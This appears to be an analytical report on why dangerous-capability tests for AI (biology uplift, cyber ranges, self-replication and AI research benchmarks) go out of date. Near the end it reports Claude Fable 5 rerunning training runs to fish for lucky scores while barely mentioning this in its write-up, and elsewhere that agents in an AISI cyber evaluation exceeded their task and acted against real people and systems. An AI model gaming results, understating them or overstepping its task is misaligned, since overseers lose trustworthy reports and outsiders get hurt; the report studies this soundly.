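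Refusals now interfere with testing. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of SecureBio's questions about dangerous human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent. SecureBio can then score a model only on the questions it answered, which may not be typical of the rest. GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks in a protein-design test that the results supported few conclusions. Better safeguards therefore make the underlying capability harder to measure, unless the developer supplies a version without them. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, giving SecureBio a variant that had not learned to refuse.

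### Uplift studies

Two uplift studies from February 2026 are especially useful to compare because both gave novices models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In one study the novices worked at a computer, and in the other they worked in a laboratory.

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without. Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor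 of about three and a half. On VCT, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while experts scored 22.2 percent.

Models working alone often did even better than novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5 percent and the novices with AI scored 42.2 percent, so the novices evidently didn't get everything the models could provide. On one long virology task, novices with AI did no better than the control group, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance. Two weaknesses of the study are that ten people did all the written questions and that a few participants found some of the questions from the public tests online.

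In the laboratory study, the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices five tasks. They defined success in advance as completing the three central ones: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models ran without safety filters, so blocked answers cannot explain why the group with AI did no better.

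This is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small hindrance, no effect and a more than twofold improvement. The upper end does make a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with those models and in those conditions.

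There were also signs that AI helped modestly. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The study suggests several reasons why high benchmark scores did not carry over to novices' work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice doesn't know what to ask. Novices also struggle to notice wrong answers, which mattered because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials for the assembly task. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth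 weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so using them more was not enough to narrow the gap.

By the time such a study is published, the models have changed. Work in the Active Site laboratory ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of that work, and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra was released in September, ten weeks after the first, limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. An eight-week trial that began on the day of Sol's limited release would have left two weeks for analysis before GPT-6 Astra came out. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory studies perhaps every six months. Even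 then, a company would have to make decisions about its newest model using results from an older one.

### Did the tests expire, or did they never measure the risk?

People were arguing over what these tests show before the laboratory results came out. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes how some people pointed to models scoring in the top 1 percent on the Biology Olympiad, a school competition, while others replied that such tests reward knowledge of facts anyone could have looked up. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged policymakers neither to rely on nor to mandate assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour.

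The people who make and use the tests concede much of this. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed for a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still used VCT in November, says that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. On this reading, models got better at answering test questions in 2025, but the tests did not expire, and the danger may or may not have changed.

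The argument that the tests expired depends on low scores having once been informative. Li and colleagues thought that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacked the knowledge to help an attacker. If so, the benchmarks once provided real information about safety but stopped doing so as models improved. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks similarly. It accepts that uplift studies are the strongest evidence but still counts benchmarks as weaker evidence.

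The critics are right that a high score on LAB-Bench, WMDP or VCT could never have shown that a model was dangerous. A low score could help rule danger out, but tests can lose this use as models improve, as the expiry reading holds. LAB-Bench is the clearest example, because models found parts of it very hard in 2024 and most of that difficulty had gone within a year. WMDP was a weaker test for ruling out danger, since two small models already scored far above chance when it came out. VCT came out too late to rule out danger in frontier models.

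The Active Site trial compared people with and without AI at a single moment. It did not compare weak models with strong ones, so critics go too far if they take its result as proof that knowledge tests have no connection with real risk. To find out whether benchmark scores predict laboratory success, researchers would need to give similar novices several generations of model and see whether the novices' results improve as the scores do. The earlier public laboratory trials that Hong and colleagues cite cannot supply this comparison, because they had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

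## What happened to the cyber tests?

A model's hacking ability is in one respect easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons, because the model can carry out a whole attack inside a simulation and software can check whether it worked. Evaluators have therefore been able to replace cyber tests that had become too easy with more realistic ones, moving from capture-the-flag exercises to flaws in real software and then to cyber ranges. Models caught up each time, and two of them solved AISI's hardest range the first time the institute used it.

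### Capture-the-flag exercises

Anthropic tested general hacking skills with Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the exercises in *Cybench* from four recent competitions and rated each by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5 percent. Without hints, no model solved an exercise that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Models had plenty of room to improve, and the researchers intended the benchmark to "remain relevant for years to come".

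Zhang and colleagues also wrote that publishing their code carried limited risk because current models failed on difficult tasks. This rule-out argument was probably sound in August 2024, but the tests made only a light effort to draw out what the models could do. In the main runs, each model had one attempt of at most 15 steps, and the software kept only the last three steps in memory. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts, a different interface and hints that broke each exercise into parts, it succeeded on 27.5 percent of the exercises, including one that had taken people just over two hours.

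Cybench stayed useful for about 18 months. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it could no longer use existing cyber benchmarks to track progress. In April, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench exercises that Anthropic could run, succeeding on all ten attempts at each. Anthropic judged that Cybench was no longer "sufficiently informative" about frontier models and said it might stop reporting capture-the-flag results. It had also found that its grading software had marked some correct answers wrong, so some earlier scores may have been too low.

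AISI's private exercises lasted longer. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 percent according to gentic.news, against 68.6 for Mythos Preview and 52.4 for the older GPT-5.4. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5, so these scores do not show which of the two models was better.

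Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find unknown flaws in real software and often turn them into working attacks, which Cybench does not measure. In a June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI reported sceptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's danger, since GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. But a tie on capture-the-flag exercises shows only that the two models are about equally good at those exercises.

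### Flaws in real software

CyberGym, a benchmark from 2025, comes closer to testing that ability. It has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in open-source software. The model gets a general description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83 percent in April 2026, up from 67 percent for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. CyberGym therefore still separated the two models when Cybench could not, and Anthropic thought it better reflected what models can do.

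Anthropic also built a test from its own work on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had helped find flaws in one version of Firefox, but it produced only two working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaws, Anthropic turned the task into an evaluation of 250 trials, run without several of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models.

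Anthropic found that nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 trials were much less varied than they appeared. When it reran the test without those flaws, Mythos Preview still did best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better than it had before. Judging from a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognised the two most promising flaws but could not exploit them, and that it explored more widely once they were gone. So a model's score can rise when evaluators remove what they think is the easiest part of a test.

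ExploitBench is more demanding than CyberGym because the model has to develop a complete exploit from a known flaw. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the British and American government institutes were using it in July to assess a Chinese model. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent and described the benchmark as saturated.

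Another version of ExploitBench uses flaws from the preceding three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0 percent on this version, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark. Contamination may explain the large drop, because people publish fixes and explanations for older flaws, which can then end up in training data. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. These scores don't show which explanation is right. Rebuilding a test with recent flaws helps in either case, but evaluators then have to rerun older models on the new version to measure progress.

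By September 2026, the cyber tests named in Anthropic's summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and OSS-Fuzz, which also uses real software. Cybench was not among them.

### Were the public tests useless?

In July 2026, while US agencies were preparing a classified benchmarking process, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* argued that policymakers and companies were losing the ability to predict what models could do. Its main source, Armadin co-founder David Slater, said his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He said that by the last quarter of 2025 Armadin had concluded that these benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless".

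Armadin sells continuous AI red-teaming, so it benefits if customers think free public tests are worthless. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so their scores are good evidence of what a determined team could achieve, but weaker evidence about the models everyone else was using.

Anthropic's system cards later confirmed that Slater was right about Cybench, but his claim was too strong for public benchmarks in general. The best Anthropic model still failed a third of CyberGym's tasks in February 2026, and in September the best OpenAI model failed more than half of ExploitGym's. His more important complaint, which would hold even if every score were low, was that public tests covered only basic skills and were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

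### The UK institute's first two ranges

AISI had reached a similar view by early 2025, when Ghanem described its move from adapting public capture-the-flag exercises to building its own networks, or ranges. These exercises usually test one skill at a time, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. The table shows how many times a model finished each range.

| Model | Results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
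|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 2 or 3 of 10 | none | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | – | – | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's test range modelled on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so it might have got further with a higher limit. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small and vulnerable company networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would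 succeed against a well-defended one. AISI also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models.

That happened within weeks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. The model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and became the first to finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range. Models had then beaten all of AISI's ranges.

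Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. The rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. So could the difference between the two successes that gentic.news reports for GPT-5.5 and the three that *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. But one success is enough to show that a model can finish a range, so the three successes on Cooling Tower are more informative than the three extra ones on "The Last Ones".

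### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one that the designers did not know about.

AISI told each model to take administrative control of the company's research systems and gave it no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a few months before them, failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, but an attacker with that success rate can try again after a failure.

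Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and some compared it with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would need. The comparison is more useful for judging how long such tests last. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported.

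The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the systems, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. In April, by contrast, outside testers had found that Mythos Preview could not discover any new exploits in a properly configured and up-to-date test environment. The two tests were different, so the results do not show exactly how much models improved, but they do suggest that models gained an ability that capture-the-flag exercises hardly test.

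The conditions of the test limit what follows from it:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold.
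- One set of built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but the last could work either way, since a small network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI also kept the models off the internet, a limit real attackers would not face. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide might improve them. Thesis9 adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, too, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so its failures do not rule out the capability.

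### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety framework defines the "Critical" cyber level in words, and a model can reach it in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, without human help, in many real-world systems that matter to society and are hardened, meaning their owners have deliberately tightened security. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

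In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it said the model met the threshold. AISI had tested a pre-release version the week before and published its results on 1 December. AISI thought the results supported the rating, mainly because both Astra models had done what the second route describes.

This is stronger evidence than the biology tests provided, because the models performed a task very close to the one in OpenAI's definition. The results also match the company's ratings of its older models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at High, never solved the range.

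The weak point is that OpenAI's definition does not specify how hardened a target must be. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, and GPT-6 Astra beat it every time. Both findings can be right, because hardening is a matter of degree and Zero Energy lacked some protections. The rating looks justified on balance, since the models had to find their own way through a network that experts had designed to resist attack. A sceptic could still reasonably ask to see the result repeated without the setup error.

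The rating concerns what the model can do, and the public version has safeguards that AISI's version lacked. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cyber requests and vets users who want a less restricted version. The NCSC's response to AISI's findings, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), nevertheless argues that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

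### What the replacement tests measure

Newer tests are meant to measure more than whether an attack succeeds. Slater wanted tests to cover longer attacks and record the effort or money each one takes. In June 2026, Irregular released a benchmark of offensive tasks, such as reaching a restricted network, and Wiz and Vals AI have been developing similar benchmarks.

Cost can still distinguish models after they all pass a test. Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt at Zero Energy, but the newer one solved the range for $168, about 60 percent less than the older one's $429. That matters for security because more people can afford a cheaper attack. But cost also depends on what a company charges for its model, so a price cut could look like an increase in ability.

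A cyber range with many steps lets evaluators compare models that never finish the attack, as AISI did when it measured how far Opus 4.6 got on "The Last Ones". But a long test can still go out of date, because a model that can recover from its mistakes may get through a long series of fairly easy steps.

Active defenders are the most important addition, and public results cover them least. Zero Energy did not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access once someone noticed it, or do lasting damage to a working company. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Irregular's separate tests of several skills suggest that stealth may be a weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. It scored 52 percent on evading detection, compared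 with 51 for the older model.

So the model that solved Zero Energy every time had hardly improved at a skill the range barely tested. The range therefore does not reliably predict what would happen to a company with a good security team. Well-defended organisations are not necessarily safe, though, since a 52 percent success rate is far from zero and an attack may finish before anyone reacts. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with live monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. The next version of Zero Energy will also test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which should show how much the setup error mattered.

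More realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents were given this access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring of the agents.

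## What happened to the tests of autonomy and AI research?

Evaluators use autonomy tests to find out whether a model could do harm without a person directing it. They test whether it can work alone on long tasks, copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running, and do AI research. Research ability worries developers because a model that could replace their scientists might speed up progress in every other area, including biology and hacking, and leave less time to prepare safeguards. METR's comparison of company safety frameworks lists automated AI research, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the three most common concerns. Only some of the frameworks cover self-replication.

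Autonomy and AI research skills are harder to score than hacking, because a researcher has to choose a promising problem, notice when a result looks wrong and decide when to give up. Evaluators therefore started with engineering tasks that software could grade. By early 2026 models had mastered most of those tasks, and companies had begun to rely on the opinions of their staff and on internal records instead.

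### Self-replication and research engineering

AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With only the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 groups. Models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

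A model has to complete every stage to replicate, so evaluators can argue that it is unable to replicate by showing that it reliably fails one stage. The average score on RepliBench is therefore a poor guide to safety, because a model could improve on most of the tasks and still be unable to replicate, or become able to replicate by improving on only a few.

To test research ability, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) at METR built *RE-Bench*, a set of seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making machine-learning software run faster. They compared models with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per attempt, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Whether models had caught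 up with people therefore depended on how long the test lasted, and METR later measured this effect directly.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs that developers reported and fixed in open-source Python software. For each bug, the model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the benchmark to the company's safety framework, in which completing software tasks without human help was a key part of the "Medium" level for autonomy.

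By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI checked whether the models or the benchmark were responsible, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. These roughly 82 tasks made up 16 percent of the benchmark. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description, so they rejected repairs that worked. If nobody could solve the flawed tasks fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that.

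OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them it used release notes for the software it was fixing in its written reasoning. OpenAI then tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks. That conclusion goes a little further than its evidence, which showed that models had seen some of the tasks but not how much this raised their scores. Dropping the benchmark still looks right, because flawed tests were lowering scores and exposure was raising them, and nobody knew by how much.

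OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Working tasks could account for at most about 70 points of that score, so at least about 10 points must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix would pass.

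Both benchmarks were built from fixes that people had made for other purposes, and OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. OpenAI also used AI agents to find many of the flaws, which it says was previously too expensive to do at this scale. Better models therefore help people find bad benchmarks, even though they also make benchmarks go out of date faster.

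### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time, called its time horizon, instead of a percentage. The tasks come from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST, and a set of short software problems. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

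A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task a model can do, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people. It also does not mean that the model succeeds on exactly half of all two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

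A curve of this kind has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The formula shows why the measure loses precision once there are too few long tasks. Suppose k is 1 and the longest tasks in the set take people eight hours. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of them has a horizon of 12 hours. At 70 percent the horizon is about 19 hours, at 80 percent it is 32, and at 90 percent it is 72. If the set contains only ten such tasks, with one attempt at each, one more success could raise the estimate from 32 hours to 72.

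METR's real estimates ran into this problem in 2026. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few very long tasks and that METR often had to estimate how long they would take a person. In May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

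The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, h and k, so METR (2026) cautions against treating the 20 and 80 percent horizons as separate measurements. When k is 1, the 20 percent horizon is always four times h and the 80 percent horizon is always a quarter of h. A model that improves only on very hard tasks flattens the curve, and its 80 percent horizon can then fall even though it got no worse at any task. This is a problem for safety because someone worried about an autonomous model would want to know what it can do reliably as well as what it can do half the time.

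METR's measure is good evidence that models are improving fast, but much weaker evidence that a particular model has passed a particular number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data because METR treats human times as exactly known and leaves out failed attempts. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

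Others object to the choice of tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that when METR sorted its tasks by how messy they were, meaning how much they resembled real work, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. The article argues that this should have been the headline result. Models have since improved a great deal, so the figure is out of date, but METR agrees that its tasks are much less messy than most jobs.

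In November 2026 METR published an enlarged set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate a model would reach month-long tasks in about eight months, so METR will soon need even longer ones. Paying several experts to spend a month each on a task would be very expensive, so METR would probably have to rely more on estimates of how long tasks take people.

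### Staff judgement and company records

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so these tests could no longer show that it fell below the company's threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better supporting software could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

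METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published the same month. The report also drew on a staff survey, which METR found provided little evidence about the overall risk. Few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, based on other evidence, including its own tests. METR's updated review adds that Anthropic's argument depended substantially on material the public could not see.

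People who use a model every day notice failures that no benchmark includes, so their opinions are useful. But a survey like Anthropic's is a rule-out test that relies on the judgment of people who work for the model's developer. They also have to predict what the model could do with tools that nobody has built yet.

Later in 2026, companies began to publish measures of the actual work their models did. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Without Anthropic's definition of leading a piece of work and a sample of the records for people to rate independently, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from Claude doing more and how much from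 the way a Claude model assigns credit.

OpenAI's records raise similar difficulties. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

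OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with a wider set of measures, including spending on agents, researchers' views, experiments run and an internal index of model capability. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. Performance varied a lot by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing code for inference (running finished models).

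The 46 percent success rate comes from real work, which makes it more realistic than a benchmark score but harder to interpret, because researchers choose which jobs to give the agents. The rate will understate progress if they give better agents harder jobs, and overstate it if they learn to avoid jobs that agents usually fail. OpenAI admits that many of its figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, the number of experiments per researcher rose, but so did the company's computing power.

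### How much an outsider could check

The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR did secure the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

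So readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR had no reason to flatter the company, but third parties still cannot repeat the analysis. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very unsure how to combine the evidence.

The result matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". A model lineup crosses it when capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had already crossed it, based on METR's published findings. She had not seen the redacted evidence. The published data cannot settle the disagreement, because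 the central estimate is right at the threshold and the range extends well above and below it.

Cotra also shows how easily people can confuse measures of acceleration. On her assumptions, a company's overall AI progress can be twice as fast when its researchers' labour is about ten times as productive. Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, it grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up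 at about 12 times.

Independent groups can run narrower tests without a company's records. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Another laboratory could repeat this experiment, and no participant has to work without AI. But it compares two models on one task, so it does not show how much either speeds up research as a whole.

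### Tests with room left

Some newer tests are still hard for the best models, mostly because they require judgement or a complete piece of research. In one part of METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

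Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. Kelly Hong (2026) then tested six models, including two newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

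Epoch's InnovationEval is the public test that comes closest to automated AI research. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a method for improving a trained model, run the experiments and write up the results. Epoch compared their methods with one recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

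The 15 percent figure depends on how one counts. Counted generously, Sol reached 35 percent, but its method slowed training, and it seems to have copied earlier techniques. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up. Epoch excluded these gains, but a company that let software grade the same test might have counted them.

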